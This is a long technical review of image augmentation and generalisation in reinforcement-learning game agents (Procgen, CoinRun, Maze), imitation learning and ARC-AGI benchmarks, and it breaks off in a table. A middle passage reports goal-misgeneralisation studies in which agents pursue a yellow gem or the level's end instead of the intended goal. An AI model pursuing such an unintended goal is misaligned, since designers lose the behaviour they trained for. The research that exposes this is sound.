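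Random convolution was the best alteration when CoinRun agents were tested on unseen themes, but with feature matching it averaged 22 per cent below PPO on ordinary held-out levels. Poor tuning may explain part of this shortfall but can't explain all of it. Raileanu and colleagues used the settings that Lee and colleagues had recommended for CoinRun, which is one of the games where the method did well. Its score of 9.3 there was the highest of any method in the per-game table. But Laskin and colleagues used the standard Procgen settings, and random convolution still fell below PPO in all three of their games at 200 levels, losing nearly half the score in StarPilot.

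The method can help only a little on ordinary test levels because they share artwork with the training levels, so the agent rarely encounters unfamiliar colours. When Laskin and colleagues changed the artwork in CoinRun, colour changes worked better than cropping.

Shared artwork can't explain a score below PPO's, however. The method averaged 87.6 even on the training levels, so part of the damage happens during training. In Chaser, BossFight and BigFish, its training scores were about a third or more below PPO's. Learning from filtered images seems to be a large part of the problem, because random convolution matched or beat PPO in Chaser, Miner and StarPilot when DrAC kept the filtered images out of the PPO objective.

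A third possibility is that the filters remove useful colour information. BigFish fits this explanation, since all three whole-image colour changes hurt there, but rotation hurt just as much and doesn't change colours. StarPilot fits poorly, because greyscale and jitter matched PPO at 200 levels while random convolution scored 11.0. Unlike greyscale and jitter, random convolution also blurs and distorts edges. A bullet may be only a few pixels wide in a 64 by 64 image, so the loss of detail might matter more than the loss of colour. These experiments didn't test this directly.

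The exact size of the shortfall is also somewhat doubtful. In Leaper, random convolution with feature matching scored 3.2 on training levels and 6.2 on held-out ones. The same table includes IBAC-SNI, which limits and adds noise to the information passing through the network, and which scored 4.8 on training levels of Heist and 9.8 on held-out ones. Held-out levels come from the same generator as training levels and should not be easier. Raileanu and colleagues ran each method with its original authors' code, so a difference in how that code measures scores could explain the gaps. Laskin and colleagues' results still suggest that random convolution does worse than PPO in BigFish and StarPilot, but the average of 78.0 may be far off.

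### More levels, larger networks and a better order

A well-chosen image alteration can raise scores on new levels more than doubling a small training set does. In BigFish, going from 100 to 200 training levels raised PPO's score from 1.9 to 4.3, while cropping raised it to 5.4 with 100 levels. In StarPilot, coloured cutout with 100 levels also beat PPO with 200.

Designers who can generate levels freely can improve generalisation more reliably by training on more of them. In Cobbe and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, IMPALA solved 80.3 per cent of held-out levels after training on 500 levels, 84.8 per cent after 1,000 and 90.9 per cent after 2,000. No alteration in any of these comparisons had nearly as large an effect as adding thousands of levels.

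The network matters about as much. With 500 training levels, replacing the small network with IMPALA raised the success rate by about 10 points, slightly more than the small network gained from having 4,000 levels. A larger IMPALA, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels, did better still, but further increases in size helped less. In *Evaluating generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning with Procedurally Generated Environments*, Freire (2021) found that a network with small filters in its early layers could generalise as well as a deeper residual one. Freire also found that augmentation generally helps, though how much depends on the game.

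Changing which levels the agent practises on can help too. Raileanu and colleagues' comparison includes prioritised level replay, which returns more often to levels where the agent still has a lot to learn. It averaged 128.3 on held-out levels without altering the images. Combining it with UCB-DrAC gave a gain of 76 per cent over PPO, close to the 79 per cent expected if the two separate gains multiplied ($1.283 \times 1.397 \approx 1.79$). The methods therefore seem to fix largely different problems, unlike the remedies in CoinRun, which overlapped.

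Mazes need far more levels than CoinRun does. Cobbe and colleagues built a visually simple maze game in which each square is a wall, an empty space, the goal or the agent, and the agent sees only the 9 by 9 squares around it. These are the results for IMPALA with a memory unit:

| Training mazes | Training mazes solved (%) | New mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
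| 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |

The mazes had very little decoration, but the agents still overfitted to thousands of them. They must have learned the arrangement of the walls, which recolouring would not have changed.

### Hiding most of the level

One way to stop an agent from recognising a layout is to show it less of the layout. Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, using a game based on *The Legend of Zelda* in which the player must fetch a key and reach a door without touching enemies. Their agents trained on five hand-designed levels and were tested on 45 others.

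Despite the title, the method is deterministic. The program centres the image on the character, rotates it so that the character always faces the same way, and crops it to the immediate surroundings. It also rotates the agent's movements to match.

| View | Training levels won (%) | New levels won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole level | 76.7 | 0.4 |
| Centred and rotated | 75.0 | 0.9 |
| Centred and cropped | 66.7 | 5.2 |
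| Centred, rotated and cropped | 65.7 | 22.0 |

A win rate of 22 per cent is poor, but it is remarkable after only five training levels. Cropping made the biggest difference, presumably because a small patch of one level often looks like a patch of another. But it also removes information the agent may need, such as the location of a distant door, and Ye and colleagues expect the method to do badly in games where distant events matter.

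They also had to replace the character with a plain square, because the agents were using its rotated pixels to work out which way the level was facing and then repeating a memorised solution. This happened in a simplified game where the key and door were always on the left in training and on the right in the test. Even with the plain square, agents that saw the whole level without rotation won every training level and none of the test levels. Rotation alone raised the share of test levels won to 70.5 per cent.

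### Exploring when the agent is unsure

Hiding the layout doesn't always prevent memorisation, because an agent with memory can identify a level from its own movements. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, using a version of Procgen's Maze with invisible walls and an invisible goal. An agent can find the walls by bumping into them, recognise which training maze it is in, and follow the route it learned. After training on 128 mazes, an agent with memory solved 85 per cent of them this way, but it did about as well as random play on new mazes.

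The agent still overfitted in the invisible maze, which has nothing left to recolour. This seriously limits any method that only makes the agent ignore appearances. According to Zisselman and colleagues, methods based on invariance, including UCB-DrAC, had brought little improvement in Maze and Heist.

They proposed training a separate agent to explore instead of to reach the goal. Its reward at each step depends on how different the current screen is from earlier ones in the same episode:

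$$r(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{\text{near}} \rVert$$

Here $s_t$ is the current screen, shrunk to 21 by 21 pixels, and $s_t^{\text{near}}$ is one of the most similar earlier screens. Standing still or retracing steps earns little reward. In Maze, the agent learns to visit every square it can reach and to avoid the cheese, because eating it would end the episode and prevent the agent from earning more reward.

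This behaviour carried over to new levels far better than ordinary goal-seeking did. The table shows each agent's generalisation gap after training on 200 levels, measured by its own kind of reward.

| Game | Trained to explore (%) | Trained to reach the goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7 | 38.8 |
| Jumper | 8.5 | 27.5 |
| Miner | 4.3 | 13.1 |

The exploring agents had memory and the goal-seeking agents did not, but giving the goal-seeking agents memory made their results worse. The two groups' results probably differ because a rule such as "follow the wall" works in every maze, while the shortest route to the cheese is specific to each one.

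Exploration alone doesn't win games, so the full method, ExpGen, combines the exploring agent with several goal-seeking ones. On a new level, each goal-seeker proposes an action. If they agree, the program takes that action; otherwise, it follows the exploring agent until they agree again. Disagreement is a sign that the goal-seekers are relying on what they memorised, since each has memorised slightly different things.

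ExpGen solved 83 per cent of new levels in Maze and 74 per cent in Heist after training on 200 levels. The previous best in Maze was 66 per cent, from a method that acts more or less at random when its agents disagree. Raileanu and colleagues' scores, out of 10 in both games, correspond to 57 per cent in Maze and 24 per cent in Heist for PPO, and 63 and 40 per cent for UCB-DrAC. The training set-ups differ, but the gap is too large for that to be the only cause. In these two games, handling uncertainty well has helped far more than any image alteration.

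Wandering does little harm in a maze, where a slow success counts as much as a fast one, but it could be harmful in a game full of enemies. Zisselman and colleagues also combined ExpGen with IDAAC, a method that trains the network to ignore irrelevant features. This combination gave the best results on the full suite at the time.

*Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) shows another way that exploration helps. Agents that imitated people who could see only their immediate surroundings did better on new levels of Maze and Heist than agents that imitated people who could see the whole level. Both groups of agents saw the full image, so the difference came from the more exploratory behaviour that the first group copied.

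### Recent Procgen scores

Newer work continues to improve on plain PPO without hand-chosen image alterations. In *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and Zhang (2025) train two agents together. Each has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a policy, which chooses actions from them. Every image passes through both encoders, producing two sets of features. Each agent is trained to act the same way on both sets and to make the other agent's policy respond differently to them. The other agent therefore provides the disturbance that would otherwise come from recolouring the image.

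On eight hard Procgen games with 500 training levels, the two agents averaged 5.45 and 5.51 on the full distribution of levels, compared with 2.87 for PPO. These averages cover the whole of training, so they reflect how quickly an agent learns as well as how well it plays at the end. BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70 per cent of the difference. Scores hardly changed on Dodgeball and fell on CaveFlyer. Xie and Zhang stopped training after 50 million steps, a quarter of the recommended length, and did not include Maze, Heist or Jumper.

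*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* reports results for all of Procgen under the standard easy protocol. Its method stabilises Q-learning, mainly by preventing errors in the predicted returns from compounding. On a scale where 0 is the Procgen paper's minimum score for a game and 1 is its maximum, the method averaged 0.40 on held-out levels and PPO averaged 0.33. Converting Raileanu and colleagues' scores to the same scale gives about 0.32 for PPO and 0.42 for UCB-DrAC. UCB-DrAC, a 2020 method that alters images, therefore scores about the same as the 2026 method, which improves value learning, and both are below the midpoint of the scale.

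The Q-learning method made its largest gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, three of the games where cropping works best. Visual overfitting alone can't explain PPO's low scores in these games, since a more stable learning rule also improves results. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult, which the paper attributes to sparse rewards and the need for exploration and long-range planning.

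## Games in which colour carries information

In Heist, one of the games where agents still struggle, each key opens only locks of its own colour. An agent that ignored colour would have to guess which lock to try. Training an agent to ignore a feature is harmless only if that feature never changes the right action. If it does, randomising it can limit the agent's score however long it trains.

### What an indifferent agent loses

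Suppose a game shows two fruits of the same shape, one on the left and one on the right. Red fruit kills, blue fruit is food, and the food is equally likely to be on either side. Swapping red and blue turns a screen with the food on the left into a screen with the food on the right. An agent that responds identically to both screens goes left with some probability $p$ on each, so its average chance of finding the food is

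$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(p + (1-p)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $p$ is. The harm comes from an altered image that looks exactly like a genuine one with a different right answer.

Rules about matching colours are less fragile, but recolouring each object independently can still break them. Suppose the agent holds a red key that opens the red door on the left but not the blue door on the right. If the designer picks red or blue at random for each object, each door matches the key half the time, so the agent can't use matching to choose the right door. For example, if the key turns blue while both doors keep their colours, the key matches the door it doesn't open.

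If the designer instead swaps red and blue across the whole image, the key and the left door both turn blue and the right door turns red. The rule "open the door that matches the key" still works.

| Rule | Each object recoloured independently | One permutation for the whole image |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door that matches the key | Lost | Kept |
| Red kills | Lost | Lost |
| Collect the round object | Kept | Kept |

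The second row has one exception. If the sky is always blue in the original game, a red sky reveals the swap, and the agent can learn that fruit the colour of the sky is safe. This rule still works after the swap because it is another matching rule.

The alteration also has to keep different colours distinct. Greyscale conversion applies one formula to the whole image, but if that formula is a plain average, pure red (255, 0, 0) and pure blue (0, 0, 255) become the same grey (85, 85, 85). A red door and a blue door then look identical, and the agent can't use colour to tell which one a key opens.

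An agent that has to remember a key's colour needs the colours to stay fixed until it reaches the door. The random-convolution procedure draws a new filter every 256 steps, so the colours could change during a long episode. A game that keeps the collected key on screen avoids this problem.

### Gold and silver coins

Lee and colleagues tested random convolution on a colour-dependent task by adding good and bad coins to CoinRun, distinguished by colour (for example, gold and silver). The agent had to collect the good coin and avoid the bad one. It trained on one fixed layout, and only the background changed in the test. The agent learned the task and did much better than plain PPO on the new backgrounds.

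This result is weak evidence about colour, because the layout never changed and the agent could learn where the good coin was. Lee and colleagues give the same explanation. They expect their method to fail if good and bad objects differ only in colour. They also argue that it can handle a puzzle with coloured keys and doors, since objects of the same colour still match after filtering, but they report no experiment to support this.

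For harder cases, they suggest changing the share of clean images in training, which is normally one in ten. A rough calculation shows how far this might go. Suppose an agent always picks the right coin on a clean image and guesses on a filtered one. At test time the method averages the policy over several draws, each with a one in ten chance of leaving the image clean, so the expected probability of picking the right coin is

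$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$$

Raising the share of clean images to one half gives 0.75. Raising it to 1 gives perfect play in this example, but that is PPO without randomisation. The designer could keep the filters in training and test only on clean images, but the feature-matching loss trains the network to produce similar features for clean and filtered images, which makes it harder for the network to treat them differently.

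Clean images protect an agent best when it can tell them from altered ones. Ko and Ok tried a deliberately useless alteration that turns the whole image black. These are the scores on training levels:

| Training method | Heist | Chaser |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no alterations | 9.20 | 5.63 |
| DrAC | 7.35 | 1.49 |
| Distillation throughout training | 6.72 | 5.43 |
| Distillation after training | 8.60 | 5.10 |

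Distillation after training did fairly little damage, even though a black image contains no information. The game never shows a black screen, so the network can learn a separate response to it without changing how it plays normal frames. It can't do this for a red–blue swap when the swapped frame could be a real one. Random convolution probably falls in between, because many of the colours it produces look unlike anything in the game.

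### Procgen games where colour matters

Ko and Ok sorted the Procgen games by whether the view is centred on the character, which makes cropping risky, and whether colours carry important meaning, which makes recolouring risky. Their main benchmark uses cropping but no recolouring in BigFish, Chaser, Dodgeball and Plunder, so these are presumably the games where they think colour matters. Chaser resembles Pac-Man, where the ghosts change colour when the player can eat them.

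Heist is not in this group, despite its keys. Ko and Ok applied both colour changes and cropping to it, as they did to Maze, which has a similar structure but no keys. Comparing the two games roughly indicates how much colour changes harm performance when colours have to match. The table shows scores on training levels. Plain PPO scored 8.8 to 9.0 in Heist and 9.75 in Maze.

| Alteration | Heist: DrAC | Heist: distillation throughout | Maze: DrAC | Maze: distillation throughout |
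|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 5.95 | 5.15 | 8.10 | 9.12 |
| Greyscale | 6.24 | 5.51 | 9.46 | 9.20 |
| Colour jitter | 7.22 | 7.63 | 9.46 | 9.30 |
| Random crop | 7.58 | 8.15 | 9.03 | 9.63 |
| Coloured cutout | 8.47 | 6.10 | 9.41 | 9.27 |

The contrast between Heist and Maze is clearest with greyscale, which lowered the Heist score by 29 per cent with DrAC and 38 per cent with distillation, but the Maze score by only 3 and 6 per cent. This would be expected if agents need colour to match keys to locks. But colour probably explains only part of the difference, because Heist is also harder to learn, and coloured cutout, which doesn't recolour the keys, lowered the distilled agent's Heist score by almost a third.

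Random convolution hurt Heist agents when applied during training, even though keys and locks still matched in colour. Altering the colours can leave a rule intact but make it harder to learn, because the agent has to compare two unfamiliar colours instead of recognising a particular key. Distillation after training avoided most of this harm, with a score of 8.72.

It is also unclear whether colour itself is the problem in the four games where Ko and Ok avoided colour changes. Adding coloured cutout to DrAC cut the training score by 82 per cent in BigFish, 48 per cent in Chaser, 26 per cent in Dodgeball and 24 per cent in Plunder. In the other seven games they tested, the loss was at most 4 per cent. Cutout leaves everything outside its rectangles in its original colour, so these four games seem sensitive to visual disturbance in general. A rectangle that covers a small enemy may do as much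 harm as changing the enemy's colour.

Other results are inconclusive. Raileanu and colleagues found that cropping was the best alteration in all four games, but also in Heist and Maze. *Deep Reinforcement and InfoMax Learning* (2020) combines cropping with colour jitter in an auxiliary loss and lists BigFish and Chaser among the seven games where this helped. The cropping could account for that benefit, but the result at least shows that agents can tolerate some colour variation in both games.

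### Speed shown as a shade of grey

The original CoinRun contains a less obvious colour signal, two small squares that show the character's velocity. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the left square runs from black at full speed left to white at full speed right, and the right square from black at full speed down to white at full speed up. Both squares are therefore mid-grey, about 128 out of 255, when the character stands still. One of the 16 visual features extracted from an early layer of the paper's trained agent responded to these squares or to the left edge of the screen.

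Alterations affect this signal very differently:

- **Channel shuffling, hue changes and greyscale** leave it intact, because the squares are already grey.
- **Inversion** reverses it. Full speed right, 255, becomes 0, which normally means full speed left.
- **Brightness changes** rescale it. At half brightness, full speed right becomes 128 and looks like standing still.
- **Random convolution** tints the squares. It multiplies every shade of grey by the same three numbers, one for each output channel, so black stays black and the other shades keep their relative spacing.

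After inversion, a brightness change or a random filter, an agent without memory can work out its true speed only from the rest of the frame, for example from something whose original colour it knows. Lee and colleagues' agents had no memory and still learned CoinRun with random convolution, but their results don't separate the effect of this ambiguity from the filters' other effects.

The designer can avoid the ambiguity by leaving the squares that show velocity unaltered, or by removing them and giving the agent several frames or a memory. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents could learn adequately with either several frames or a memory, but learned fastest and generalised better when the velocity was painted into the image.

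### Following the colour instead of the shape

An agent can also rely on colour when the designer wants it to use something else. Hilton and colleagues' agent failed only about 1 in 200 CoinRun levels, yet it once mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin, which raised its predicted chance of success from 95 to 98 per cent for a single step. Its low-level features seemed to be mostly memorised colour patterns, which are enough to identify objects in a game with little visual variety.

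In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a changed environment but pursue the wrong goal. In one experiment, they trained an agent in Procgen's Maze to reach a yellow diagonal line. They then gave it mazes containing a yellow gem, which shared the original goal's colour, and a red line, which shared its shape. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

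If the designer wanted the agent to collect lines, the agent learned the wrong goal. But the training reward was equally consistent with "reach the line" and "reach the yellow thing".

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image to 64 by 64 pixels in this experiment made the line disappear in about half of the mazes, but the gem in only about a fifth. The agent may therefore often have chosen the gem because it could not see the line. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, where both objects stayed visible. These changes also cut the time to train an agent from 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which made their large number of training runs practical.

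Most agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several of the first 100 had no preference and navigated just as well. The agents differed only in their random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so choosing an object 80 per cent of the time counts as a full preference in this test.

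Much of this preference depends on whether an agent happens to detect the yellow line through the red or the green channel, and the backgrounds seem to influence which one it uses. With textured backgrounds, agents chose a green line over the yellow gem much more often than they chose a red line over it. With black backgrounds, the difference was much smaller. Procgen's textures contain unequal amounts of the three colours, so a channel that makes the goal stand out in one set of artwork may be less useful in another. The artwork used in training can therefore affect which object the agent later pursues.

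The channel explanation doesn't account for all the results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel. They expected these agents to go for the line when offered a yellow line and a red gem, but about half pursued the gem. The researchers could not explain this. Another agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, as though it had learned something about both colour and shape.

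### Whether colour shuffling would help

Channel shuffling should stop an agent from relying on a single channel, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not test this. Even if it does, the agent may not learn the shape.

The shuffled training line is yellow, magenta or cyan. Each of these colours has two bright channels and one dark one, so its channel values add up to 510, compared with 255 for pure red, green or blue. An agent that learned to look for the higher total would still choose the yellow gem over the red line, because it would have replaced one colour rule with another without learning the shape.

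Giving the line a completely random colour in each episode would remove this rule too. But because the training mazes contain only one goal object, the agent might learn to approach anything that isn't floor or wall, in which case it would not have learned to prefer a line to a gem. To make shape matter, the designer would probably have to add gems in the same range of colours to the training mazes and reward the agent only for reaching the lines.

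Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun experiment supports the idea that training has to separate the intended goal from other features that coincide with it. When the coin was always at the right-hand end of training levels, agents learned to run to the end and generally ignored the coin when it appeared elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made agents much less likely to ignore it. Recolouring would not have helped, because the misleading cue was the coin's position.

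A little variety isn't always enough, however. In another version of Maze, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and agents learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

Shuffling colours would also be the wrong choice if the designer wanted the agent to collect yellow objects. The original training levels are consistent with both that goal and collecting objects of a particular shape, and randomising colour favours the shape goal.

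### Sparing the pixels that matter

Some methods try to keep useful colours by altering only the unimportant parts of the image. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* describes one called task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA). TLDA treats a pixel as relevant if a small change to it can greatly change the network's output (a large Lipschitz constant), and alters only the other pixels.

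This approach is circular, because it uses the agent's current behaviour to decide what the agent should pay attention to. If changing a spike's colour shifts the probability of jumping by 30 percentage points, and changing the colour of the cloud above it shifts it by 25, the method treats both as relevant and leaves their colours unchanged, so the agent can keep relying on the cloud. The opposite error is likely early in training. An agent that hasn't yet learned what keys do barely responds to their colour, so the method may recolour them and make the rule harder to discover.

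Changing only part of the image can also break a colour match that a whole-image change would preserve. If the method leaves a red key unchanged but turns the red door green, the two no longer match, just as when each object gets its own random colour. To preserve the match, the method would have to leave both the key and the door unchanged or recolour them in the same way.

Information from outside the agent can help identify which features are relevant. Game engines can label the objects on the screen, and the same paper mentions work that guides agents with human gaze or with maps of what people consider important. Its own method avoids such help so that the agent learns from the ordinary reward signal alone. Instead, the method tries to identify relevant features by whether they help predict what happens after each action.

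Prediction tests relevance without depending on what the agent currently uses, but the test is imperfect. The paper gives the agent's shadow as an example of something visible but irrelevant to control. The shadow moves with the agent, so it is easy to predict, and the prediction loss does little to make the network discard it.

The method is also biased against colour because its consistency loss uses random convolution and random overlay. If red objects kill the agent, the prediction loss may encourage the network to keep their colour, while the consistency loss encourages it to discard that colour. The outcome would depend on the balance between the two losses. The paper's experiments use simulated control and robot tasks, which are not designed to test this conflict.

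In a game, the designer usually knows the rules and can list the few colours that matter, such as those of keys, locks and the squares that show velocity. Manually exempting these colours from shuffling, or recolouring matching objects together, is probably more reliable than using a partly trained agent to infer which colours matter.

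## Imitation learning and pretrained game-playing models

An agent can also learn by copying recorded play instead of seeking reward. The recording pairs each screen $s$ with the action $a$ that the player took there. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to give those actions a high probability. With an alteration $f$, the loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \pi(a \mid f(s))$$

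Behavioural cloning avoids most of the trouble that altered images cause in PPO because it doesn't use PPO's probability ratio. Suppose the policy jumps with probability 0.5 on a clean image and 0.1 on a recoloured one. If the demonstrated action is a jump, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.69$ on the clean image and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ on the recoloured one, so training corrects the network most strongly on the images it handles worst.

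Behavioural cloning doesn't predict returns, so altering the images can't disturb those predictions, and its recordings stay the same however badly the agent plays. It also doesn't use clipping, which was the suspected reason PPO failed on large robot models when their actor received altered images.

When augmentation alters a recorded screen, the recorded action must still be right for the new screen. Yadgaroff, Sestini and colleagues (2023) state this as an assumption in *Improving Generalization in Game Agents with Data Augmentation in Imitation Learning*. They change the observation slightly, keep the action, and use their knowledge of the game to choose changes that should leave the action valid. Mirroring a CoinRun screen but keeping the label "right" would break the assumption, as would swapping the colours of poison and food.

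### Altering numbers instead of pictures

Yadgaroff and colleagues worked with the games company Electronic Arts, which wants agents that can test games during development. Designers keep changing a game while they build it, so a test agent has to cope with versions that don't exist yet. Domain randomisation isn't always feasible in production.

Instead of images, the agent receives the relative positions of its goal and a button, facts about itself, such as whether it is touching the ground, and a map of the surrounding space. Each of the map's 5 × 5 × 5 cells holds a number for the type of object there. The agent has to cross part of a city, press the button to open a door and get inside before the door closes. People recorded 78 episodes of this task, totalling 15,380 steps.

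The six alterations act on these numbers. Four add noise to the continuous values, rescale them or set some to zero. The fifth blends each state with the next, and the sixth blanks out 12 of the category labels, much as cutout hides part of an image. Yadgaroff and colleagues applied up to three alterations in sequence and tested the agents in four modified versions of the city, with the building moved or turned, or with more obstacles. Agents trained with the best combination did 1.6 times as well as agents trained without alterations.

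That figure probably overstates the benefit somewhat, because it is the best of 41 combinations (one, two or three of six alterations, in any order). The tests changed the layout but not the graphics, so the study supports augmentation in imitation learning but provides no evidence about colour.

Kim and colleagues provide better evidence about colour. They trained two real robots by imitation, and the robots succeeded with recoloured objects only after training on redrawn recordings.

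The recordings used for imitation mostly show situations that a competent player gets into, so after a small mistake the agent may face a situation that nobody recorded and then make a larger mistake. Recolouring does not address this separate weakness, because it leaves the agent's positions in the recordings unchanged. Adding noise to those positions might help a little, because it supplies examples from just off the recorded path.

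### One permutation for a whole puzzle

Colour shuffling suits the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) puzzles well. These are the static predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A grid has at most 30 × 30 cells and ten colours.

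The program draws one permutation of the colours and applies it to every grid in the puzzle, including the answers. Suppose the rule is that blue cells turn red:

| Grid pair | Original | One permutation for the puzzle | A new permutation for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | blue → red | green → yellow | green → yellow |
| Second example | blue → red | green → yellow | orange → grey |
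| Test | blue → red | green → yellow | pink → unknown |

With one permutation, the puzzle has a new rule that the examples still reveal. With a new permutation for each pair, they no longer agree on any rule about particular colours, and the puzzle can't be solved. In symbols, if the original rule $R$ turns $x$ into $y$, then

$$\tau(y) = \big(\tau \circ R \circ \tau^{-1}\big)\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

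so the shuffled puzzle follows the rule $\tau \circ R \circ \tau^{-1}$. The program translates the solver's answer back with $\tau^{-1}$.

If colours are permuted across the whole screen, an ordinary game agent can no longer rely on a rule such as "red kills". An ARC solver can still work out what each colour does from the examples given with each puzzle, so shuffling removes only the colour associations that carry over from one puzzle to the next. One of these, treating a certain colour as the empty background, may be worth keeping, and a designer can preserve it by leaving that colour out of the permutation.

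Shuffling is also useful after training. de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, describe a system for the second, harder set of puzzles that uses spatial and colour symmetries when it produces and ranks answers. It generates about 180 candidates per puzzle, then checks how probable each one is when the same puzzle appears in different forms. A simple version of such a score, for a candidate $y$ and a puzzle $T$ under $K$ permutations, is

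$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p\big(\tau_k(y) \mid \tau_k(T)\big)$$

Suppose the network gives one answer a probability of 0.6 in the original colours and 0.01 after a shuffle. It gives another answer 0.3 both times. The average log-probability is −2.56 for the first answer and −1.20 for the second, so the program picks the second. An answer that is probable in only one set of colours is likely to depend on something other than the rule. Lee and colleagues use the same principle when they average over ten random filters at test time.

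It is hard to tell how much colour contributes, because de Oliveira and colleagues give no separate figure for it when they explain how their competition score rose from 3.75 to 27.08 per cent. They credit a different network, running on all the test puzzles instead of half, longer training and extra training tasks. Their 200-million-parameter network clearly relied on some kind of augmentation, since they had only 1,120 public puzzles and used symmetries and other transformations to expand them to more than 2.3 million.

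The closest evidence comes from varying the order in which the network reads the cells. Presenting the same grid along different paths, such as row by row or in a snake pattern, came with a rise from 19.86 to 25.00 per cent. Like a colour permutation, this changes how the puzzle is presented but not the puzzle itself. The result suggests that varying the presentation can matter a good deal, but a network that reads a grid as a sequence may be much more sensitive to order than to colour.

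### Unseen games with unknown rules

*ARC-AGI-3* makes the test interactive. The agent gets a coloured grid and a list of permitted actions, but no instructions or stated goal. "Unseen" is a stronger condition here than in Procgen because the rules are new, whereas Procgen changes only the layout and perhaps the artwork.

The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The private games are harder, and the designers deliberately made them differ from the public ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps public-game scores off its official leaderboard because a program can score 100 per cent on those games by replaying recorded human moves.

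The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes to finish it. If a typical good first-time player takes $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent earns $(h/a)^2$, up to a cap. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human therefore earns 25 per cent.

The designers also ban cultural conventions such as green for "go", so preconceptions about colours don't help an agent. Colour shuffling would therefore suit these games, as long as the program used the same permutation for every level of a game. Later levels build on earlier ones, so if an agent learns on level 1 that orange blocks move, those blocks need to stay orange on level 2.

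Published descriptions of the leading entries don't mention training on shuffled colours. StochasticGoose, from Tufa Labs, won a preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58 per cent. It used a small convolutional network and reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen. By June 2026 the three best competition entries all ran general-purpose open models, according to ARC Prize. The winner, also from Tufa Labs, had its model write and run Python code to study the game. The other two showed a model pictures of the board and asked for the next action. These descriptions are short and don't rule out colour shuffling, but Tufa Labs attributed its gains to better base models and to using images alongside text.

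The second-placed entry, Reki, included a fallback rule that gets some of the benefit of colour shuffling without any training. When the agent has to click somewhere to explore, the rule prioritises small, button-like shapes in rare colours. Unlike a rule that prioritised red shapes, this one picks the same shape after the palette is permuted, because the same shapes still have the rare colours.

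### Current scores and where they come from

Large commercial models now score far higher than these early entries. In the table, the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game) carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider adapter (%) |
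|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

The first row is for the semi-private games and comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The other rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the December results. Faisal doesn't say which set of games was used, but it was presumably the semi-private one too, given the leaderboard's rules. Tufa Labs scored 72.56 per cent to win the separate competition on the fully private games, where entries have to run offline.

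When the benchmark opened in March, the best commercial model scored 0.5 per cent on the semi-private games. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize attributes much of the model's success to its ability to turn an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, which it tracked in its own shorthand.

A Procgen agent learns the rules over millions of training steps and stores them in its weights, along with any colours that happened to accompany them. A large pretrained model works out the rules while playing a new level, and can drop a wrong guess about a colour after one or two actions. Its earlier training on very varied images and text may also have had some of the same effect as visual randomisation, but these scores are not enough to tell.

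They do measure the effect of memory. At the "high" reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 54.8 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. Similar help did much less for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Keeping earlier reasoning and condensing the history only tripled its low scores, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A near-perfect score evidently needs both a strong model and a good memory, so Constantin (2026) goes too far in crediting the harness alone in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

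### Pictures, numbers and programs

Experiments on the 25 public games separate some of these factors. Han, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, built a harness with no trained parts of its own and added its features one at a time, using GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Setup, each row adding to the one above | Score on public games |
|---|---|
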